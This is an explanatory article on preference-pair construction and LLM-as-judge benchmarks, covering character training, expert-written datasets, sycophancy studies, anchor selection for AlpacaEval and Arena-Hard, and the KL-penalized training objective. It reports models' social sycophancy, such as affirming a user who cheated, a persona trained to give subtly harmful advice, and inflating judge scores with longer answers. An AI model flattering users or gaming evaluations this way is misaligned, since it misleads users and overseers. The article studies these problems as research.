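Averages can also hide a bias. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the anti-stereotypical continuation 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral. But it did so only 36% of the time for gender and 42% for occupations, compared with 57% for race and 60% for religion. The religion figure comes from only 78 pairs.

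Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes the most. But when they offered it a stereotypical continuation that made sense and a sentence unrelated to the text, it preferred the unrelated sentence 56% of the time. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reversed this preference, and the model then also favored stereotypes overall.

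## Pairs that set a target answer against the default: character training and expert answers

To change a model's default answers, developers can use them as the rejected answer in every preference pair, with a target answer as the chosen one. The two answers can then differ in values much more than in standard datasets, where the gap is usually small. But the target answer often has a different author from the default, so the two also differ in ways the developers didn't intend to teach.

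### How Open Character Training builds its pairs

AI companies use "character training" to shape a chatbot's personality and apparent values, but they publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version. They trained three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas. These include a sarcastic assistant, a "loving" one, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and a "misaligned" one that gives subtly harmful advice.

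For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It gets the constitution as hidden instructions and is told to express the traits without mentioning them. Its answers become "chosen". The model being trained, called the student, answers the same prompts without the constitution, and its default answers become "rejected". The student then trains on only the user's prompt and the two answers, without the constitution.

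DPO then makes the teacher's answers more likely relative to the student's defaults. Maiya and colleagues add a smaller term that rewards imitating the teacher's answer directly. In a last stage without preference pairs, the student writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers use these texts for supervised fine-tuning.

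This gives the model a new default. To test how firmly it holds, the researchers told the trained models to drop any role-play, and in one version asked for "a neutral, natural tone and style". A classifier still recognized the persona more reliably in their answers than in those of a model without this training that had only been given the constitution as an instruction. Asking a model to answer neutrally therefore doesn't necessarily remove the values and style it learned in training.

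### What the trait-preference test measured

Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits each model prefers to show. They gave the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 of these judgments. Elo is a chess rating system in which only the differences between scores matter, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

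Before training, Qwen more often chose methodical and formal traits, Llama colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable ones. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The lower figure shows that the rejected answers weren't the same for every student, so "loving instead of the default" teaches each model something different. For example, a calm, informal answer from the teacher could teach Qwen to be less formal and Gemma to be less excitable.

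The rise to 0.87 has at least two possible explanations: the three students learned from the same constitution, and they learned from the same teacher, which then judged their traits. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models as judges may make the results circular. Training with two different teachers and using a third model as judge would help separate these explanations.

They also report that training suppressed traits opposed to the persona, even though the constitutions list only desired traits. They take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. However, Elo scores are relative, so some traits must fall when others rise. The loving persona's drop in arrogance shows that arrogance fell relative to other traits, but it doesn't measure how arrogant the model's ordinary answers were before or after training.

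### Three features that always change together

Suppose a developer uses this method to teach a model to put family duty first. For the question about lending money to a sister, the teacher writes a family-duty answer that is longer than the student's default and has the teacher's usual phrasing. If the same is true of every pair, the chosen and rejected answers always differ in persona, length and authorship. With a weight $w$ for each feature, the Bradley-Terry model gives

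$$P(\text{chosen beats default}) = \sigma(w_{\text{persona}} + w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{author}})$$

The training data can determine only the sum of the three weights. If the sum is 3, the chosen answer beats the default 95% of the time, no matter how that sum is divided among the weights. The table shows the predictions from four possible ways of dividing it, for new pairs that differ in only one feature.

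| Weights for persona, length, author | Training pairs | Only persona differs | Only length differs | Only author differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 95% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0, 0, 3 | 95% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 5, −1, −1 | 95% | 99% | 27% | 27% |

A simple reward model whose weights all start at zero would learn the equal split, because every training step changes the three weights by the same amount. It would then prefer a longer answer to the default 73% of the time, even if the two gave the same advice about boundaries and differed only in length. A language model doesn't have three separate weights for these differences and may rely on whichever is easiest to learn, so the real split could be better or worse.

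The teacher could write both answers, one with the constitution and one without, at the same length, so that only the persona weight affects the result.

A trait that both answers share cancels out of the comparison. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by varying the number of bold section headings. Before DPO, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading.

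The model had learned to favor more headings rather than to aim for three. Training could also amplify an accidental difference in length or phrasing beyond anything in the training answers, although it might do so less if the answers differed in many other ways.

Traits that the chosen and default answers share don't cancel completely in Open Character Training, because the extra imitation term rewards everything in the chosen answer.

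### What did the students actually learn?

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the personas appeared and how well they held up. Their main experiments don't measure how much of the change came from the length or style of the teacher's answers. They could have measured this by adding one version in which the teacher answered without a constitution and another in which the student played the persona itself. The concern about authorship is therefore an inference from how they built the pairs, rather than a finding about the trained models.

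The sample answers show that training changed more than the persona's values. When asked whether it's normal to call the police about a neighbor's barking dog, the original Llama gave a six-item numbered list with bold headings. After DPO for the "nonchalant" persona, it gave three chatty paragraphs with much of the same advice, such as checking noise rules and talking to the neighbor. Training made the answer shorter here instead of longer, but the problem is the same, since a model could learn to avoid lists simply because its default answers used them. An informal layout is arguably part of being nonchalant, but it's harder to see why a persona that cares about humanity should use fewer bullet points.

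The same teacher wrote the chosen answers for every persona, so comparing personas partly controls for authorship. The loving and misaligned personas moved the trait scores in very different directions, which authorship alone can't explain.

Changes common to all the personas probably aren't caused by the personas' traits. Qwen's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose from 59.5% to 70.0% with the loving persona, 70.2% with the flourishing one and 67.2% with the misaligned one. A loving or misaligned character shouldn't help much with this task, but the teacher's writing, the shared prompts or the final fine-tuning stage might. Llama's scores there didn't rise, so this isn't a general effect of the method.

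### When experts write the accepted answers

Having people write the target answers avoids copying a teacher model's habits, but it adds differences between human and machine writing. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset based on Islamic ethics, theology and law, which seven experts built over about a year. The experts put questions to three models and marked each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, then wrote a better answer, edited an existing one or approved one unchanged.

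This produced 5,386 preference pairs. Experts wrote the accepted answer in 91% of them, and models supplied all the rejected ones. The experts cared about values as well as style. When they later reviewed weak answers from the trained models, they objected when an answer treated a disputed view as settled or confused historical practice with religious teaching. They also counted some noncommittal answers as failures, so an answer that one reader finds neutral could be a clear error under this framework.

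An expert's answer differs from a model's in other ways. It may cite different sources, use more specialized vocabulary, or leave out the usual friendly opening and offer of further help. If these habits appear often enough in the accepted answers, a model can learn them instead of the expert's reasoning.

Some steps in the process made the two kinds of writing more alike. The "expert-written" answers include model answers that experts had lightly edited. A language model also corrected the grammar, formatting and style of the finished answers, and a model translated the samples between Arabic and English. However, the model's corrections could add a new difference, since Sencar and colleagues describe them only for the experts' finished answers.

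In the other 9% of pairs (487), both answers come from a model. If a reward model trained only on the expert-written pairs also chose correctly on these, that would be good evidence that it had learned more than how to recognize an expert's writing.

A separate problem is that the experts discarded questions that every model answered well. This makes sense if the aim is to find failures, but it leaves few examples of a default answer that needed no change, so a model can't learn much from the pairs about when to keep its default.

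To test the data, Sencar and colleagues trained versions of a small Gemma model, and the three senior experts compared the versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had written them. The version trained on the experts' answers with SFT won 51.3% of judgments against the baseline and lost 14.4%. The version also trained on the preference pairs won 28.0% of judgments against the SFT version and lost 20.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

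This is weak evidence against using such pairs, because they made up less than 3% of the 195,000 preference pairs in that training run. The experts' agreement with one another on this comparison was also barely above chance.

The trained models wrote much longer answers, and longer answers were more likely to win. The baseline averaged 152 words, compared with 340 after SFT and 335 after adding the preference pairs, so in this experiment the extra length came from SFT and not from setting expert answers against defaults. Sencar and colleagues argue that some of the length is intended because their framework calls for more context, but they can't rule out that the judges simply preferred longer answers.

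### A human baseline for sycophancy

Researchers can also compare a model's defaults with what people say. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* for social sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's actions too readily. They collected 3,027 requests for advice along with human replies, and measured how often human and model replies endorsed what the user had done. The human rate was 39%, and the average for 11 models was 47% higher, which apparently means percentage points.

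Asking users which answer they prefer probably wouldn't fix this. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Training a model on their preferences would reward the same sycophancy that shows up when model answers are compared with the human baseline.

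In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to be less socially sycophantic. For each question, the model lists people whom the user's actions could affect. If a researcher asks about using AI to write conference reviews, for example, the list might include the people whose papers are under review. The model then writes ten answers, some from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model plays the user and each listed person, accepting or vetoing each answer in each role. An answer that everyone accepts becomes "chosen" over one that somebody vetoes.

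The same model writes both answers in each pair, so authorship can't explain how they differ. Across four models, the average gap from the human endorsement rate fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's endorsement rate fell from 82.6% to 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%.

These rates count only answers that explicitly endorse or criticize the user's action, and most answers do neither. The table gives approximate counts for 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates.

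| Who answered | Explicitly endorsed | Criticized | Implicitly endorsed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 190 | 193 | 522 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 95 | 20 | 846 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 137 | 145 | 662 | 56 |

By these counts, the default Qwen explicitly endorsed users about half as often as people did. Its rate was still high because it almost never criticized them. The training made the model more willing both to endorse and to criticize users, which the drop from 82.6% to 48.6% doesn't show.

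The close match with people also depended on tuning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adjusted their prompts and settings to match the human rate on other questions from the same dataset. In Qwen's training, the endorsement rate was 83% after one round, 70% after two and 45% after three, before a final correction. The researchers suspect further rounds would keep lowering it. The method can move a model towards the human rate, but the researchers had to know that rate to decide when to stop.

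### Whose advice is the baseline?

The human replies came from professional advice columnists and top-voted Reddit answers. Cheng and colleagues note that these replies probably reflect prevailing American norms. They say they wanted to measure how common sycophancy is, not to define ideal behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also warn that Reddit users don't represent all cultures. People who vote on strangers' conflicts may also favor blunter advice than they would give a friend.

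Even this baseline varied, from 39% in the earlier study to 50–53% in the samples that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used with a slightly different judging prompt. One of their four models, Granite-4.1-8B, already matched the human rate by default, and training moved it away from that rate, so its default answers were better, at least by this measure.

A human average can also be more useful than the individual replies behind it, because one person's reply to one question is a noisy guide to what people in general would say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built pairs in which the chosen answer took the same position as the human reply to that question. The model learned to rank every training pair correctly, but its endorsement rate on new questions was 89.4%, no better than before.

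Training a model to take no position didn't solve the problem either. When a user said that he didn't love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the "neutral" model replied that his feelings were valid and didn't address the cheating. The reply wasn't an explicit endorsement, but he could easily read it as an endorsement.

In the experiment, models also learned an unintended difference. After the main training, they sometimes replied as a character in the user's story, for instance by describing their own hurt feelings. Qwen did this in 26.7% of its answers to statements about harmful actions. Some candidate answers had been written from other people's points of view, so that voice may have been more common among the chosen answers. On advice questions, models made this mistake more often as the researchers gave more weight to imitating the chosen answer.

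They fixed most of it by adding pairs in which the preferred answer used an assistant's voice and the rejected answer used a character's, which cut the figure to 4.9%. The three-feature example suggests the same remedy of finding the unintended difference and adding pairs that target it separately.

### Keeping the default but changing its opponent

It is still reasonable to use default answers on the rejected side. If a developer wants to change what a model says by default, its default answers show exactly what has to change. The unintended differences come mostly from the preferred answer.

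*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) tested this by varying only the chosen answers. The rejected answers were always defaults from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, much as the teacher does in Open Character Training. In another, it revised the default but kept most of it intact. In a third, it picked the better of two defaults.

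The table shows the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 points during training. APO-zero is a variant of DPO that pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, whereas DPO controls only the difference between them.

| Chosen answer | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch by GPT-4 Turbo | −6.9 | −2.7 |
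| Default revised by GPT-4 Turbo | −1.7 | +2.9 |
| Better of two defaults | +0.6 | 0.0 |

Revisions did better than new answers with both methods, but they improved the model only with APO-zero. On a later version of the benchmark, revisions also helped with DPO. Imitating the new answers through SFT raised the score slightly, so the answers themselves weren't bad. They did harm when they were paired against the defaults in training, presumably because many of the differences were unrelated to quality.

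The revisions weren't perfectly minimal. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a sentence about the city's status as a culinary capital. The revised and original answers shared 43% of their vocabulary on average, compared with 24% for answers written from scratch.

Smaller differences also make it harder to tell which answer is better. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) had a model improve its own first answer and labelled the revision "chosen". GPT-4 agreed with that label 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. When a larger model's answer was "chosen" over a smaller model's, GPT-4 agreed 88.0% of the time. A useful revision therefore clearly improves the intended feature and changes as little else as possible.

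To teach values, the target answer could keep the default's bulleted list about lending to a sister and change only the advice about boundaries. Changing only the advice would make less sense for a sarcastic persona, because the developer wants to teach the tone.

### Can weak answers still teach?

A target answer can be useful without being excellent. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. With the original Tülu 3 preference data, which was made with much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, the average reached 63.0.

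The default can also be the preferred answer in a pair. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller Llama model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

This suggests that a developer who can't obtain perfect family-duty answers may only need pairs that differ clearly in the right direction. But a better chosen answer isn't always enough. Training made the student worse when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers, although both were better than what the student could write.

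They also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that learning from two weak teachers can improve a stronger student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the ideal classifier, with 1 for a perfect match. The left side is the useful part of the difference between the teachers. $s$ measures how much the rest of that difference aligns with the student's existing errors. In a model with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely align, so $s$ is usually close to zero.

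The proof doesn't cover language models, but it suggests when an accidental difference is most dangerous. A teacher's habits appear in pair after pair, so they aren't random. If a student already pads its answers and the target answers are always longer, the teacher's habit matches the student's error, and training is likely to make the padding worse. If the target answers are always shorter, the difference could help.

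## One anchor for every model: AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Benchmarks also compare other answers with a default, but to rank models rather than train them. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each use one model's default answers as the anchor, and an LLM judge picks the better answer in each comparison.

A single anchor reduces the number of verdicts needed, because $M$ models form $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. For 22 models and 750 prompts, comparing every pair takes 173,250 verdicts, while using one of the models as the anchor takes 15,750. Adding another model takes 750 more verdicts with the anchor, instead of 16,500.

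### Which models served as anchors

AlpacaEval began in 2023 with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its anchor. GPT-4 soon beat it 95.3% of the time, which left little room to measure improvement. In January 2024 the developers switched to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and closer to the state of the art, according to AlpacaEval's documentation.

Arena-Hard first compared models with an early GPT-4 model, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) call a "strong baseline" in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Other models soon overtook it. Among the 72 models on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the leader averages 0.79 against it on a scale from 0 to 1. Version 2.0 uses o3-mini as the baseline for its 500 coding and math prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks o3-mini 12th on those prompts.

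Whatever its quality, the anchor scores 50%, because that is the score any model gets against itself.

### Testing 22 anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, tests how much the choice of anchor matters. The researchers had five judges compare every pair among 22 models on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, including 250 for creative writing, which produced 866,250 verdicts. They then used each model in turn as the only anchor and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the judge's own all-pairs ranking and a human ranking from votes on LMArena.

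They measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

The main results are for one judge, DeepSeek-V3. Agreement with its all-pairs ranking fell from 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor to 0.818 with o3, a drop of 0.139. In other words, the first ranking reversed about 5 of the 231 pairs and the second about 21. Agreement with the human ranking fell from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor to 0.324 with o3, a drop of 0.257. (The study's text gives 0.19 for this second drop, which doesn't match its full table.)

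The model o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges, on both measures:

| Judge | All-pairs ranking, best anchor | All-pairs ranking, o3 as anchor | Human ranking, best anchor | Human ranking, o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
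| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

The choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. When the judges compared every pair, their agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a gap of 0.181.

The anchor that best reproduces the judge's all-pairs ranking isn't always the one that best matches the human ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was among the worst anchors at reproducing the all-pairs ranking (0.844) but the second best at matching the human ranking (0.571). Six anchors matched the human ranking better than the all-pairs ranking did (0.495). Some of that may be luck, since the best of 22 noisy results will usually look good.

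Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the all-pairs test on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the benchmark's own anchor, scored 0.782, and only the much weaker Falcon 40B did worse. The best anchors scored 0.964. Arena-Hard's developers chose a better anchor, o3-mini, which scored 0.948 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, close to the top.

### Why middling anchors work best

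If $k$ of $M$ models beat the anchor on a prompt, the verdicts rank each of those $k$ models above each of the other $M-k$, which orders $k(M-k)$ pairs. They don't rank the models within either group.

| Models that beat the anchor, out of 22 | Pairs told apart, out of 231 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 121 |
| 6 | 96 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 |

A very strong anchor wins nearly every comparison and a very weak one loses nearly all of them, so $k$ is often close to 0 or 22. For example, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. An anchor of medium strength splits the models more evenly.

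Don-Yehiya and colleagues say this wastes two-thirds of the budget, which is a little too harsh. The judge indicates whether a win is slight or clear, so two models that both lose to o3 can still get different verdicts. With those margins counted, a random pair of models got different verdicts on 45.5% of prompts when o3 was the anchor and 61.1% when o3-mini was. But the formulas that produced the rankings discarded the margins, so much of this information was lost.

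Anchors that separated a higher percentage of pairs also gave rankings that agreed more closely with the all-pairs ranking. Differences in this percentage accounted for about 59% of the variation in agreement.

A middling anchor has a drawback, however, because close comparisons are less repeatable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times under identical instructions. Between any two runs, the verdict of win, tie or loss changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. It changed on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins. The changes mostly canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models, because its neighbors' scores were so close.

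Which anchor counts as middling also depends on the models being compared. If a developer compares only the strongest models, the best anchor will be stronger too. An anchor that works well will become a poor choice as newer models overtake it.

### How many prompts are enough?

Prompts on which two models get the same verdict against the anchor can't help to rank them. Suppose one model does better on 55% of the prompts that do separate the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting this edge with a standard one-sided test, researchers need 617 such prompts. Because an anchor separates the models on only some prompts, the benchmark has to be larger:

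| Share of separating prompts won by the better model | Separating prompts needed | Total with the best anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard has 750 prompts, enough to detect a 60% edge but not a 55% one. With a typical anchor, detecting a 55% edge takes 1,143 prompts, or about 930 if the test uses the size of each win.

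A larger benchmark may not make up for a bad anchor. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues increased the number of prompts from 50 to 750, the average anchor came to match the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs method did, but agreement with the human ranking stayed far lower when o3 was the anchor.

### When preferences go in a circle

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive: if model A beats the anchor and the anchor beats model B, then A should beat B. A judge can violate this without making any careless mistakes. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and the answers rank like this:

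| | Accuracy | Detail | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Anchor | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Model B | Worst | Best | Middle |

Suppose model A beats the anchor on accuracy and detail, the anchor beats model B on accuracy and tone, and B beats A on detail and tone. If the judge prefers the answer that wins on more criteria, the benchmark ranks A above B, even though the judge would choose B in a direct comparison. With B as the anchor, A would rank last.

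Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form a circle on AlpacaEval's prompts. They had two judges compare answers within four groups of three models, showing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were circular on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and most often when all three models were similar in ability. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were circular on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance.

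The problem arises partly because judges favor an answer for being shown first or last. Order affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced some circular preferences on prompts where order did not affect its choices.

Later studies report a wide range of rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), on long answers to questions, the rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports at most 1.7%, after excluding verdicts that changed when the order was reversed. That filter probably also removes many close comparisons, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that circles are common when the alternatives are nearly equal.

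*Voting with the Graph* (2025) points out that circles can come from random errors or from answers that excel in different ways. Repeating the comparisons would reduce random errors but wouldn't remove a circle like the one in the table.

Xu and colleagues found no circles among their 20 models when they averaged over all the prompts, but the anchor still affected the ranking. On average, only 61% of models kept the same position between two rankings with different anchors, and only 20% kept it across all 20 rankings. This can happen without a circle. For example, A might beat the anchor 70% of the time and B 68%, while B narrowly beats A. Some of the changes are probably also noise, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places.

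Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores avoids relying on one anchor. When both methods corrected for length, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, but the gain is modest and the test covered only 20 models. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents near its own level. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five matches.

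### Correcting for the anchor's length

LLM judges, like reward models, tend to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how easily developers could exploit this. They used GPT-4 Turbo's default answers as the anchor and compared them with answers it gave when told to be as detailed as possible. The detailed answers won 64.3% of the time, while concise answers from the same model won only 22.9%.

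To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats the anchor}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the model and the anchor, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers. The last term adjusts for how hard each prompt is. $\phi_m$ sets how much length affects the model's chances, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.

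"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" then sets the length term in the fitted formula to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 prompts. The result estimates how often the model would beat the anchor if their answers were the same length.

AlpacaEval adopted this correction in March 2024. The win rate for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers rose to 41.9%, and the rate for its detailed answers fell to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the anchor's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

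The correction didn't completely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that a model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the answer length it was told to write.

The correction also treats an answer as having no length advantage when it matches the anchor's length. If the anchor answers a yes-or-no question in six paragraphs, six paragraphs becomes the neutral length for that question. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that using the anchor's length this way is a simplifying assumption. Because they estimate $\phi_m$ separately for each model, choosing another reference length would change some scores more than others and could change the ranking.

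Arena-Hard has a similar correction that also covers headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues tested it by giving Llama 3.1 70B different style instructions. Asking for more detail raised the model's uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its corrected score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for more formatting barely changed the uncorrected score but cut the corrected one to 34.9. The correction removed the reward for detail, but it seems to have penalized heavy formatting instead of making it neutral.

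### Can an anchor's style favor some models?

An anchor that separates few models makes the ranking noisier. An anchor with an unusual style could also bias the ranking toward models that differ from the anchor in ways the judge likes.

This bias can't occur under the plain Bradley-Terry model. If the judge dislikes the anchor's style, every opponent gains the same number of points, so their order stays the same. The anchor's style can change the order only if the judge's reaction depends on which answer the anchor is paired with, as it does when the effect of length levels off.

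For example, suppose model A writes 1,500 characters and model B writes 2,500. A's content is 0.5 points better than B's, and the judge adds $\tanh(d/1000)$ points for an answer that is $d$ characters longer than the anchor's. The table gives each model's lead over an anchor whose content is as good as B's.

| | Anchor writes 500 characters | Anchor writes 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26 | 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04 |
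| Model B | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| Ranked first | A | B |

Both answers look long next to the short anchor, so B's extra length gains it little. The longer anchor falls between them in length, so A loses points for being short while B gains points for being long. An accurate length correction would put A first with either anchor, but it wouldn't correct for style features it didn't measure, such as a warm tone.

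The evidence for the first problem is strong. Arithmetically, extreme anchors should separate fewer models, and they gave worse rankings in tests with five judges and two sets of prompts. Nobody has isolated the effect of style. The anchors in both studies differed in both ability and style, so either could explain why a ranking changed. The persistently poor results with o3 on larger samples might point to a bias as well as noise, but they don't show that style was the cause.

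Researchers could test this by having one model write several sets of anchor answers with the same content but different lengths, layouts or tones. If the other models' ranking changed more than it does between identical reruns, the anchor's style would be the cause.

### What leaderboards do now

According to Yorke, Arena-Hard's documentation now recommends Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with style correction turned on. AlpacaEval corrects for length by default, but its anchor is still GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023. Current models presumably beat that anchor on most prompts, so it may now distinguish few of them, as happened with the earlier anchor, text-davinci-003. EvalScope's version of the benchmark, *alpaca_eval*, uses the same anchor without length correction, so two published AlpacaEval scores may not be comparable.

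LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no single anchor, but style can still affect visitors' votes. When LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, corrected for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes adding similar corrections to Bradley-Terry scores for LLM judges, including one for a judge's bias toward particular models.

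A single anchor is still a good choice when it is the model that people want to beat, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using such a test to draw conclusions about pairs that don't include the anchor. For three models, testing every pair takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. For a full leaderboard, they suggest first trying a few mid-ranked models as anchors on a small sample. In their tests, ten prompts and eight models were enough to identify fairly reliably which anchors separate the most pairs.

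## The starting model as the reference point of training

The reference model is normally the SFT model from which preference training starts. The penalty for moving away from this model favors the answers it already tends to give. Its effect is therefore wider than that of an anchor, which affects a benchmark only through the comparisons it takes part in.

### The penalty and its solution

Reinforcement learning from preferences normally looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

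$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the new model $\pi$. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the new model gives more answers that the reference model rarely gives. $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference counts against the reward.

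Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, which earlier researchers had already derived:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a form of Bayesian inference with the starting model as the prior.

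Suppose the starting model puts family duty first in 2% of its answers about lending money to a sister. The reward model scores every such answer two points above all the others, so annotators would be expected to prefer it in 88% of comparisons with them. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a family-duty answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises them from 2:98 to about 15:98. The trained model therefore gives this answer only 13% of the time. If the starting model had given both kinds of answer equally often, the same reward would have raised the share of family-duty answers to 88%.

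The table shows the result for other starting shares and other values of $\beta$, always with an advantage of two points.

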